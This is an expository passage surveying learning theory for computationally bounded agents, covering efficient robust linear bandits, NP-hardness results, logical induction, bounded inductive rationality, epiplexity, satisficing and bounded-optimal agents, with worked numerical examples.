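Kosoy had already shown that a large class of robust bandits allows regret of order √T, but without an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case in which everything is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the arm to the expected outcome. Arms and outcomes each lie in a ball, and the equations must have solutions inside the outcome ball, not only on its edge. For example, a farmer might choose amounts of water and fertiliser (the arm) and observe the yields of several crops (the outcome). A hypothesis could fix the expected total yield for each choice but let the adversary decide how it divides among the crops.

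The learner doesn't know the equations. Their solutions form a flat region in the space of arms and outcomes, and the learner approximates it with an ellipsoid that starts out very small. The simpler of the two algorithms works in blocks of n rounds:

1. For each arm, find the average outcomes that the ellipsoid contains.
2. If an arm has none, play it for the whole block. Otherwise play the arm with the best worst-case reward among those outcomes.
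3. Average the outcomes of the block. If the ellipsoid doesn't contain the result, enlarge it so that it does.

A small ellipsoid gives the adversary little freedom, so the learner begins with an optimistic view of every arm. If a block's average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid, the arm's reward is about what the learner expected, and noise adds at most about √n to the regret. If it lies outside, the block may add as much as n to the regret, but the ellipsoid grows by at least a constant factor, which can happen only about log n times. Total regret is therefore on the order of n log n + T/√n, and setting the block length n to T^(2/3) makes this about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret on the order of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

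The learner may never find all of the equations. If the adversary always uses only part of its freedom, the learner can't discover the rest, but it doesn't need to, because not knowing doesn't lower its rewards.

The second algorithm checks the average after every round, rather than at the end of a fixed block, and moves on as soon as the average is too far from the ellipsoid to be due to noise. When it scores an arm, it considers every outcome in the ball, not just those in the ellipsoid, but penalises outcomes far from the ellipsoid. These changes reduce the regret from about T^(2/3) to about √T, which is on the order of 1,000 for a million rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from the researchers' notes. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

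Both algorithms run in polynomial time. The slow step is choosing an arm, since the learner has to find the arm whose worst case is highest. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite each worst case as a maximum, which turns the step into a single maximisation problem with nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions there are. The problem isn't convex, but Daniel Bienstock had shown how to solve such problems approximately in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed.

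### Small changes that make it infeasible

The efficient case has very little room around it. The table lists what happens when one changes the shape of the problem slightly.

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| Arms form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) | Still efficient; the learner needs to consider only the corners |
| Arms form a cube | NP-hard, even for a known hypothesis |
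| Outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard, even for a known hypothesis |
| The arm may change how the equations weight the outcome | NP-hard, even for a known hypothesis |

Finding the best arm can be computationally hard even when the arms form a cube. Suppose some points in a set are joined by lines, and each arm assigns every point a number between −1 and 1. The hypothesis fixes one part of the outcome in proportion to the differences between joined points, and the adversary controls the other part, which is the reward. Because the outcome has to stay inside a ball, larger differences leave the adversary less room to push the reward down. The best arm therefore assigns 1 to some points and −1 to the others so that as many lines as possible join points with opposite signs. Finding this division is an NP-hard problem called MAX-CUT. Each possible division is a corner of the cube, and a cube with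 100 dimensions has about 10^30 corners to check, although it has only 200 faces.

These results concern choosing an arm when the hypothesis is already known, but they apply to learning too. Someone with a fast learner and a known hypothesis could run the learner against a simulation of the adversary's worst replies, then pick at random one of the arms it chose. If the learner's regret per round is small, this arm is probably close to the best. So no efficient learner exists in these cases unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The restriction on outcomes is serious in practice, since shares of a total, such as a budget, form a simplex.

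Kosoy and Pathak also describe a problem in which choosing well is trivial once the true hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. In every round the learner picks k people out of n and then sees which pairs in the whole group got along. The reward is the fraction of pairs among the chosen k who got along. The true hypothesis guarantees that everyone in one particular set of k people gets along, and places no constraint on any other pair. A learner that knew this set would choose it. Suppose the adversary shows the same network of friendships in every round. This network is consistent with the hypothesis for any set of k people who all get along, so a learner with low regret has to find such a set. This is the CLIQUE problem, which is NP-complete. The learner has all the information it needs after one round, as in the earlier bandit problem with a hidden formula.

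### The delaying trick

Defining an efficient learner as one with polynomial running time and regret per round that shrinks to zero excludes almost nothing, because of a trick due to Leonard Pitt. Suppose finding the best arm takes 2^100 steps. A learner could choose arms at random for the first 2^100 rounds and only then do the calculation. By then, the calculation takes no more steps than the number of rounds played, so the running time counts as polynomial in T. Regret per round also goes to zero, because the random rounds become a negligible share of the total as T goes to infinity.

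Kosoy and Pathak therefore require a rate. The regret must be at most

(a polynomial in the size of the problem) · T^(1−α)

for some fixed α above zero. Suppose the polynomial is n² and α is 1/2, with n = 100. The bound is then 10,000 · √T. After 10^10 rounds it allows a regret of 10^9, or 0.1 per round. The delaying learner would still be choosing at random, and if random choices lose 0.5 per round, its regret would be 5 · 10^9. It fails the test.

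The earlier bound for the universal simulator grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program for the process, so it also fails to meet this standard if that length counts towards the size of the problem.

### What low regret still permits

Matolcsi's main criticism is that low infra-Bayesian regret doesn't rule out as much foolish behaviour as one would hope. Suppose an agent loses 10 points whenever it observes a 1, and can also choose to throw away 1 more point in any round. Its actions don't affect what it observes. Its policy is to throw away a point every round as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to stop for good once that pattern breaks.

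This policy has low regret if every hypothesis treats the rounds separately. A hypothesis that limits the probability of a 1 makes a long alternating sequence very unlikely. A hypothesis that lets the adversary send as many 1s as it likes allows a loss of 10 per round, and such an adversary would have no reason to alternate. But if the world does alternate, the agent loses an average of 6 per round when it could have lost 5.

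Adding the hypothesis "every second observation is 0" solves this. Under it, the best worst-case loss is 5 per round, so the foolish policy has a regret of 1 per round. The hypothesis doesn't have to describe the other observations, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would need one that did. Matolcsi sees this as an improvement on classical theory but doubts that it is a large one, because the hypothesis class may need to contain very detailed hypotheses to exclude every such policy. Whenever the world allows lower losses than any of the agent's hypotheses can explain, the guarantee stops constraining what the agent does.

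Kosoy has replied that natural algorithms don't behave like this. An algorithm that picks a hypothesis consistent with its observations and follows the best policy for it would touch a hot stove only if doing so were part of the best policy under some plausible hypothesis. This is a reasonable defence of particular algorithms, but the protection it describes doesn't come from the regret bound. Kosoy has suggested looking for a stronger requirement that would rule out such behaviour directly.

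Judging actions by their worst case can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose an investment pays 100 next year unless a meteor strikes first, and a party today is worth 1. If the hypothesis puts no limit on the probability of a meteor, the investment's worst-case expected value is 0 and the agent chooses the party. If the hypothesis caps that probability at 1 per cent, the expected value is at least 99 and the agent invests. The agent's pessimism therefore depends on how much its hypotheses leave open, and can decrease as the agent learns what the adversary cannot do.

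In 2023 Matolcsi also complained that the theory consisted largely of definitions and conjectures, and advised newcomers to try their own ideas first. Proved results have since become more common. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published regret bounds that also cover reinforcement learning with finitely many states, though without efficient algorithms. The linear learner of 2026 is efficient. These results don't yet show which hypotheses a bounded agent would need in a realistic world.

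### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A regret guarantee assumes that the learner can recover from the mistakes it makes while learning. Suppose a machine earns 1 per day for 10,000 days and has a button that has never been pressed. Pressing it raises earnings to 1.1 per day in one possible world and destroys the machine in the other.

Never pressing the button gives a regret of 1,000 in the first world and none in the second, while pressing it at once gives none in the first and 10,000 in the second. The best compromise is to press it with probability 1/11, which gives an expected regret of about 909 in both worlds. If the machine lasted twice as long, the regret would double. Regret per day never shrinks, because the agent can only tell the two worlds apart by pressing the button, which may destroy the machine.

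Partial hypotheses don't help here, because an ordinary environment is a special case of a credal-set hypothesis, so an infra-Bayesian learner fails in the same two worlds. The problem can't arise in robust bandits, because the learner's actions don't change which arms are available or their worst-case values. For environments with states, the infra-Bayesian theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, no matter how the adversary behaves.

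A Bayesian agent can still use its prior to decide whether to press the button. If it gives the destructive world a probability of 1 in 1,000, pressing has an expected value of 10,989, so the agent presses. At 1 in 10, the expected value is 9,900, and the agent leaves the button alone. But if it leaves the button alone because its prior overstates the danger, it will never get evidence to correct that prior, and if it presses because its prior understates the danger, the evidence won't come in time. Matolcsi considers this the most serious shortcoming of AIXI as a model of a real agent, and points out that infra-Bayesianism was not designed to address it.

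## How can an agent reason about facts it has no time to compute?

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world undescribed, but the theory assumes that the agent can work out what follows from the part it does describe. A bounded agent often can't, because it may know exactly which program controls a machine and still not have time to run it. It then has to forecast the program's output, and ordinary probability theory doesn't explain how.

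### Certainty about every digit of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a computer will output when you know its program. The input may depend on a coin toss you didn't see, and you would have to look at the coin to find out. Or the program may report whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even, which you could work out just by thinking but haven't yet. This second kind of uncertainty is called *logical uncertainty*.

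Probability theory doesn't allow an agent to be uncertain about a fact that follows from the rules of arithmetic. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose an agent hasn't computed a particular digit, which is in fact a 7. That fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit isn't a 7, a similar argument forces the probability that it is a 7 to 0. The theory therefore describes only agents that already know every consequence of what they know, an assumption called *logical omniscience*.

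A computer can find the 87,653rd digit of pi almost instantly, but not the 10^100th. An agent can sensibly give a 10 per cent probability to that digit being a 7, because 99,800 of the first million decimals are 7s and it has no quick way to tell which distant digits are. Suppose it forecasts many distant digits and is scored by logarithmic loss, like the agent on Koop's black and white ring. If it gives each possible digit 10 per cent, it loses 2.30 every time. If it instead picks one digit at random, gives it 91 per cent and gives the others 1 per cent each, it loses 4.15 on average. The best forecast depends on the agent's resources as well as on pi, since an agent with enough time should compute the right digit and give it 100 per cent.

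### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. The agent publishes new prices every day, while a *deductive process* slowly releases theorems. On day n, for example, the process might release every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

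A *trader* is a program that tries to profit from the prices. It writes a trading strategy for each day n in time polynomial in n. Its holdings have a value under each way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems released so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents. A trader could buy one share a day, risking a limited amount until the proof appeared and gaining 50 cents a day after that.

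A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such polynomial-time trader can exploit.

Traders can correct inconsistent prices without knowing which statements are true. Suppose a slow program outputs a whole number, and the market prices "the output is even" at 20 cents and "the output is odd" at 30 cents. If each share pays $1 when its statement is true, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5 and receive $10 whatever the output.

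The number of shares a trader buys or sells must change continuously with the price. Suppose traders can buy and sell shares in the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". A share is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and nothing otherwise. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. A trader whose strategy is continuous can't go from buying to selling without passing through a price at which they do neither.

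Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices. Each day, their algorithm does the following:

1. Add the next trader from a list of all polynomial-time traders.
2. Scale down each trader's orders so that it can't lose more than a set budget.
3. Combine all the orders into one, with weights that halve for each further place on the list and each extra dollar of budget.
4. Search for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

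The combined trader can never gain more than $1 in total, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to 1. If any single trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can exploit them.

### What the prices learn

If a program can quickly write down a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. Now suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof shows that it must. The market prices of the three outputs for input n still approach a total of $1, so the market treats it as nearly certain that one of them will occur, before anyone has time to run the program on n.

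The relevant theorem for the digits of pi is about *pseudorandom* sequences of statements. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, whenever an efficient method selects infinitely many of its statements, the fraction that are true approaches p, even if the method uses the market's own prices. Under the theorem, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches p. Suppose the price of "this digit is a 7" kept falling to 7 cents for distant digits. A trader could buy one share, wait for the deductive process to settle that digit, and then buy another, gaining 3 cents per share on average without ever having more than one share at risk.

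Logical inductors are also *calibrated*, with an important exception. Among all the statements that the market prices at about 80 cents on their own day, the share that are true will be about 80 per cent if it settles at all. The exception is that it may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements, where a single unpredictable digit of pi decides whether a whole group is true. A probability of 50 per cent is right for each statement. But the latest group always makes up about 90 per cent of all the statements so far, so the overall share of true ones keeps swinging between more than 90 per cent and less than 10, and the forecasts look badly calibrated most of the time even though they are as good as possible. If the agent can find out whether earlier statements were true before it has to price the next one, the guarantee is stronger, and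 its average error shrinks to zero.

### How long the guarantees take

These theorems hold only in the limit and guarantee nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one can set every price to zero on the 23rd day and still have a logical inductor. The same is true of any finite number of days, so an agent could meet the definition and still give absurd answers for its first billion years.

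A program also cannot calculate how long to wait for the price of a provable statement to approach $1. Suppose it could calculate, for every statement and every margin, a day by which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the statement is provable. The price of an unprovable statement always settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. A program could then decide whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. No program can decide this for every statement in a theory rich enough to describe computer programs.

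Garrabrant and colleagues don't state their algorithm's running time, but call it "abysmal". Two steps make the algorithm slow. To enforce the budgets, it considers every way of labelling the traded statements true or false that fits the known theorems, and 100 statements can be labelled in about 10^30 ways. To set prices, it tries one list of prices after another. Even with prices in whole cents, 100 statements have about 10^200 possible lists.

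The list of traders causes a further delay, because the kth trader starts on day k. If the list runs from short programs to long ones, a strategy that takes 100 bits to write down may not start until around day 10^30. Early traders can also gain a great deal before the prices prevent further gains. For the 20th trader, with a budget of $5, the proof only limits the total gain to about $100 million.

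*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also criticises the theory for not providing usable estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, not to practical software. Still, the algorithm can in principle run on a computer, and it shows that one consistent standard can cover reasoning about unfinished calculations.

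### Choosing by promises

An agent needs more than prices to decide what to do. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example where knowing everything makes a choice impossible. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose the first option, and 0 if it wouldn't. Whichever option an omniscient agent knows it will take, the other would pay more, which is the contradiction of predicting oneself described earlier.

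Their theory avoids asking what the untaken option would have paid. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It has a set of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its actual rewards.
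- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it infinitely often by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total of rewards minus promises in these tests falls without limit.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take a sure payment or bet on a distant binary digit of pi. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. The table shows how three hypotheses fare if the agent can't predict the digits.

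| Hypothesis | Expected total of rewards minus promises after 100 tests | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the sure payment; it will pay what it says" | 0 | Stop rejecting it after some point |
| "Bet on the digit; it will pay 0.49" | +1 | Stop rejecting it after some point |
| "Bet on the digit; it will pay 0.9" | −40 | Keep testing it, but may always reject it |

The first hypothesis forces the agent's estimate up to at least the sure payment. The second forces it up to at least 0.49, and similar hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push it towards 0.5. The estimates therefore approach at least 0.5 in one round and 0.6 in the next. Since the estimates can't exceed the rewards on average, the agent has to earn an average of at least 0.55 per round. It can do this only by betting when the sure payment is 0.3 and taking the payment when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing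 share of rounds.

In the paradoxical choice above, the hypothesis "take the first option; the reward will be 0.5" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent learns to take that option. An ordinary regret bound would count this as a loss of 0.5 per round, because the other option's reward is 1 whenever the agent takes the first, even though an agent that took the other option would get nothing.

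### What testing costs

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth, but a small allowance lets them bid again. In round n, the ith hypothesis might receive 1/(n · i²).

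With this allowance, the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most 0.012 per round over the first 1,000 rounds, but the tenth hypothesis needs about 3 × 10^21 rounds to save enough to bid 0.5. With an allowance of 1/(i²√n), which also satisfies the theory, the tenth hypothesis needs about 660 rounds, but the estimates may be too high by 0.10 per round over the same period of 1,000 rounds. Both agents satisfy the criterion, although only the second would learn anything from the tenth hypothesis in a human lifetime.

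Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no agent can cover every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit while staying within that limit itself. An agent can cover them all if it exceeds the limit by a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly. Their agents consider only the current round's reward, so the theory doesn't cover planning ahead.

When two such agents play each other, the theory allows many outcomes. A player's *safe amount* is the most it can secure by sticking to one move, whatever the other player does. The *folk theorem* of Oesterheld and colleagues covers any probability distribution over pairs of moves that gives both players strictly more than their safe amounts. For each such distribution, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will play with frequencies as close to it as one likes. Conversely, if their hypotheses include the simplest fixed strategies, both agents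 average at least their safe amounts in the long run.

In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players might get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0. The safe amount is 0.2, so the two agents can learn to cooperate almost always, even though a player who defects against a cooperator does better in that round. If both agents happen to test defection in the same rounds, each gets only 0.2, and the hypothesis "defect, and you will get 1" loses credibility.

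The theorem shows that the agents can cooperate, but the same agents could also end up defecting almost every time. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed move can lose every time, so the safe amount is only the payoff for losing, which makes the guarantee worthless.

### Information that computation creates

Claude Shannon's theory of information also assumes an observer with unlimited time. In his theory, and in the theory that measures information by the shortest program that produces the data, a fixed calculation can't add a meaningful amount of information to its input. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that this misses what happens when machines learn. AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level without studying human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, but the trained network is large, and it would be strange to say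 that it had learned almost nothing.

A proposed measure called *epiplexity* captures the structure in data that an observer with limited computing time can learn. It relies on describing the data in two parts, first a model and then whatever the model fails to predict. The model chosen is the one that makes the total description shortest, among those the observer has time to run. The length of this model is the epiplexity. The length of the rest is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what looks random to the observer.

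A pseudorandom generator can stretch a 128-bit key into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time finds little more than 128 bits of information in the output. The output looks random to an efficient observer without the key. For that observer, it has about a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, meaning almost no structure to learn.

Calculation can also create structure. In Conway's Game of Life, an observer with enough time can predict the grid 1,000 steps ahead by applying the short rule 1,000 times. An observer with less time needs shortcuts, such as learning that a small pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps and so will move 250 cells in 1,000 steps if nothing gets in its way. A catalogue of such objects and their collisions is much longer than the rule, so the observer with less time has more to learn from the same data.

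How much there is to learn also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that generates financial crises from fixed rules. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated crises, but the epiplexity of the data can fall sharply if the model is also given the simulator's code.

Finzi and colleagues roughly estimate epiplexity from the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 4 bits per word to 3 over a million words and then stays there, the estimate is 500,000 bits. The estimate depends on how well the network learns, since training may miss useful structure. They report that higher epiplexity tends to go with better performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, but caution that it doesn't show whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

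### Treating computation as an experiment

A logical inductor receives theorems on a fixed schedule and doesn't choose which questions to spend time on, whereas a practical agent constantly has to make that choice. In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy sketched an alternative called *Turing reinforcement learning*, in which the agent is connected to a computer. It can choose to run any program on the computer for a limited time, and it treats the results as observations. Its hypotheses can model part of the world as behaving like the output of a certain program and leave the rest unspecified.

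Suppose an agent schedules ferries and needs to know the tides. A short program that simulates the pull of the moon and sun predicts them well but takes hours to run. A long table of tide times gives the answer at once. The agent could confirm the short program from a few weeks of observations, but it might need years to fill in the table by watching the sea. If it runs the simulation while the ferries are idle, it can fill in the table without further observations. Kosoy wants a guarantee that counts observation and computation separately. The agent would need enough observations to learn the simple physical hypothesis, and enough computation to learn the mathematical fact that the slow simulation and the fast table agree.

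Kosoy doubts that this kind of reasoning needs formal logic. An agent never runs a program for more than a limited time, and Kosoy sees a clear link between good prediction and high reward but not between logic and high reward. Abram Demski, a co-author of the theory of bounded inductive rationality, agrees that logical induction is infeasible and can't be how people reason. Demski still values it for clarifying what it means to guess mathematical facts well, and argues that an agent could practise on calculations it can finish and so learn to judge those it can't.

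The demand for finite-time guarantees is reasonable, because the auction example shows that a guarantee in the limit can tell us little about the first thousand rounds. But Turing reinforcement learning had no finite-time guarantee in 2019 either. Kosoy called the idea "half-baked" and expected regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses to lead to a guarantee, but hadn't worked out the details. Turing reinforcement learning also leaves a role for the kind of forecast that logical induction describes. An agent can run a program to compute the first million digits of pi, but to bet on the 10^100th digit, which it will never compute, it still has to generalise from the digits it has.

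## How can a limited agent choose problems it can solve?

An agent that can't solve its problem may be able to solve a similar one whose answer is nearly as useful. Earlier examples were learning a CNF formula in place of a DNF formula, and retraining a Go program for the current position instead of every position. Such an agent needs a standard of success it can meet and a way to tell which substitutes are worth solving.

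### Good enough, or best for the machine

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed that people have an *aspiration level*, the least they would be satisfied with, and take the first option that reaches it. Simon called this *satisficing*. The level rises if satisfactory options are easy to find and falls if they are rare. Economists had traditionally assumed that people compare all their options and choose the best, but Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this in complicated situations.

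One of Simon's examples is the sale of a house. Suppose the seller has three days and receives one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $100,000 and $200,000. On the last day the seller has to take whatever comes, which averages $150,000, so on the second day it makes sense to accept anything above that. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect $162,500, which is the right minimum to accept on the first day. This strategy gives an expected sale price of about $169,500. A simpler rule is to set a single aspiration level, accept the first offer above it, and otherwise take the last offer. With an aspiration level of $160,000, the expected price is about $169,200, only about $300 less. But a level of $180,000 would lose about $5,100, and a seller who doesn't know the range of offers can't calculate the right level. Simon suggests that such a seller start high and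 adjust as offers come in.

In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon described two ways to settle for less than the ideal. One can find the best answer for a simplified world, or a satisfactory answer for a more realistic one. He thought neither was better in general.

Satisficing doesn't tell a designer how high to set the aspiration level, or whether some other method would do better with the same effort. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose a standard that does. They point out that a chess program which searches to the end of the game will pick the right move, but may take 10^50 times too long. They therefore rank programs instead of moves. Let V(l, M, E) be the average score of program l on machine M in a set of environments E, including the cost of any delay while it thinks. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs

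l_opt = the program l that M can run with the highest V(l, M, E)

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of these programs does as well as any agent on that computer can against a given group of opponents under tournament rules. Kumar and colleagues set a similar standard for continual learning, which is the highest long-run average reward an agent can get within a limit on computation.

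Limiting the available programs can change which behaviour is best. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, unlimited players always defect. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives* (Orton, 2023) describes Abraham Neyman's theorem about players with limited memory. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round and mutual defection gives 1. If at least one player has fewer than about 36,000 memory states, a game of 1,000 rounds has an equilibrium in which both average at least 2.9 points per round. Each player punishes the other for departing from a complicated pattern of moves, and following the pattern leaves too little memory to count the rounds.

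The best program is much easier to define than to find. Orton notes that a general theory of optimal play with limited computation would have to cover a game of factoring large numbers, which would require finding the best factoring program, itself a very hard problem. Exact results therefore tend to come from narrow models.

Russell and Subramanian study agents that choose among a few ready-made decision rules. In one example, rule A takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2, rule B takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and rule C takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds. An agent that runs C finishes in time only 30 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.21 on average. An agent that runs B earns 0.25 on average, and no sequence of the three rules does better. In a simulated machine that sorts letters by postcode, the best sequence of rules did about 7 per cent better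 than the best single rule when about six letters arrived per minute. The agent ran quick rules first so it had an answer ready if the next letter came early.

### Is it worth thinking longer?

The *value of a computation* is the amount it raises the expected reward of the agent's choice, minus the reward lost to the time it takes. Suppose option X is worth 10 and option Y is worth either 4 or 14, with equal probability. Without further thought the agent takes X, because Y averages 9. If a calculation can reveal the value of Y, the agent will get 14 half the time and 10 otherwise, an average of 12. The calculation is worth doing if the time it takes reduces the reward by less than 2. If Y were worth either 8 or 10, the same calculation would gain nothing, because Y could never be better than X.

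Estimating the value of a calculation also takes time, and so does deciding whether to make the estimate. Simon objected that economic theories that treat the cost of searching as one more quantity to optimise give the decision maker even more to calculate. Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best sequence of calculations is often harder than the original decision.

Bounded optimality avoids this regress because the time a program spends reasoning about its own reasoning counts against its score, like any other delay. The best program may follow a fixed rule, such as looking six moves ahead in chess. Someone still has to find that program, but they can do so once, before the agent acts.

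Russell and Subramanian also give a method for an agent that doesn't know how much time it will have. The agent runs the best plan for a deadline of 1 second, then the best plans for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. On a machine four times as fast, this method does at least as well as a plan designed for the actual deadline does on the original machine. If the deadline comes after 5 seconds, the faster machine has done as much work as the original would do in 20. The plans for 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds take 15 seconds in total on the original machine, so the faster machine has finished them all, and the plan for 8 seconds is at least as good as the plan for 5.

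### Choosing what to learn

An agent can also reduce the number of observations it needs by choosing an easier goal. Suppose it has a million options and can find out what any option is worth by trying it once. It must try all of them to be certain of finding the best, and 950,000 of them to have a 95 per cent chance. But 299 random tries give it a 95 per cent chance of finding an option in the top 1 per cent, because the chance that every try misses is 0.99^299, or just under 0.05. The number of tries would be the same for a billion options.

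Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, designed an agent that chooses its own learning target. The agent looks for the target action that minimises

(bits needed to learn the target) + β · (average squared shortfall in reward)

The shortfall is the difference in reward between the best action and the target. The designer sets β, which determines the most information the agent should gather for a given gain in reward.

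Identifying the best of a million options takes 19.9 bits of information. Picking a random option from the top 1 per cent takes only 6.6 bits, since it narrows the choice by a factor of 100. Finding the first option on the list that is in the top 1 per cent takes about 8.1 bits for the same reward, because the agent has to identify one particular option. This helps to explain why, in the 50-option problems in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), targets that the agent computed for itself gave more reward for the same information than the target "the first option within ε of the best".

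For an agent that sets β = T/Γ, Arumugam and Van Roy prove that regret over T rounds is at most

2√(Γ · T · bits) + 2Tε

Here ε is the square root of the average squared shortfall, and Γ measures how much reward the agent must give up for each bit it learns. The first term accounts for the reward lost in learning the target, and the second for the reward lost by aiming at a substitute. The table gives the bound for Γ = 1 when the million options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes ε about 0.0058 for the top 1 per cent.

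| Rounds | Bound when aiming for the best option | Bound when aiming for the top 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 893 | 631 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,929 | 16,702 |

The easier target is better for a short-lived agent, and the best option for a long-lived one. The theorem holds for every target at once, so it guarantees the agent the smaller figure in each row, and no one has to work out which target to use.

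Setting Γ as low as 1 assumes that trying one option reveals a good deal about the others. If the options have nothing in common, the regret bound in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) corresponds to a Γ of half the number of options, or 500,000 here. Even for the easier target, the bound after 10,000 rounds would then be in the hundreds of thousands, far more than the agent could lose. The 299 random tries would still work, so the bound can be much too pessimistic.

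In experiments with up to 250 options, Arumugam and Van Roy compared their agent with Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries each action with the probability that it is the best. A very low β made the agent act almost at random, while a very high one made it behave like Thompson sampling. With some values in between, it found a satisfactory action sooner than Thompson sampling did, and with some it even found the best action sooner. The agent needs more computation, however, because before each action it draws 64 possible environments from its beliefs and runs up to 100 optimisation steps. The theory assumes that the environment is fixed and that actions have no delayed consequences.

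### Making the problem smaller

*State abstraction* treats different situations as if they were the same. A delivery robot with 1,000 possible locations and 1,000 battery levels has a million situations to learn about, but only 10,000 if it groups the battery levels into ten bands. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Shi Dong, Benjamin Van Roy and Zhengyuan Zhou proved that, in any environment, the loss per step of a simple agent of this kind is eventually at most a constant times the distortion, which measures how much the value of an action can differ between histories that the agent treats as the same. The time the agent needs to reach this level grows polynomially with the number of agent states and with the time it takes to evaluate the best policy those states allow, but it does not depend on the complexity of the environment.

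The agent gives up any reward that depends on the distinctions it ignores. If one battery band includes both enough charge to get home and slightly too little, the value of setting out varies widely within that band, so the distortion is large and the guarantee is weak. Moving the edge of the band to the minimum charge needed to get home could remove most of the loss without adding states, but the designer has to know what that minimum is.

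Another approach is to divide a task into subgoals. A walker who can go in four directions has about 10^12 possible routes of 20 steps. If the walker has to be at fixed points after 5, 10 and 15 steps, each of the four stretches has 1,024 possible routes, so there are only 4,096 short routes to check. Finding the best route for each stretch gives the best route through those points, but the best route overall may not pass through any of them.

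Reinforcement learning has a similar device called an *option*, a ready-made piece of behaviour such as "walk to the door", with rules for when it can start and when it ends. An agent can add options to its basic actions and still have the best policy available. Planning is easier if it uses only options, but then it can do no better than the best combination of them.

Subgoals can also help an agent take on harder problems over time. Orton describes lifelong learning as solving the subproblems that are tractable given what the agent knows, then being able to use the solutions to solve others. Some of what the agent learns may be misleading. Orton gives an efficient algorithm with which the agent performs, on average, at least as well as if it had known in advance which pieces of knowledge were good, provided new pieces don't accumulate too quickly.

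An agent can also limit its planning to its present situation. Simon estimated that a typical position in the middle of a chess game allows about 10^24 variations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. He examined fewer than 100 variations in each of two test positions by looking only for a move that led to a clearly won position. A player who finds a forced win this way can't do better by searching further. But a player may find nothing, or overlook a win because the resulting position isn't clearly won.

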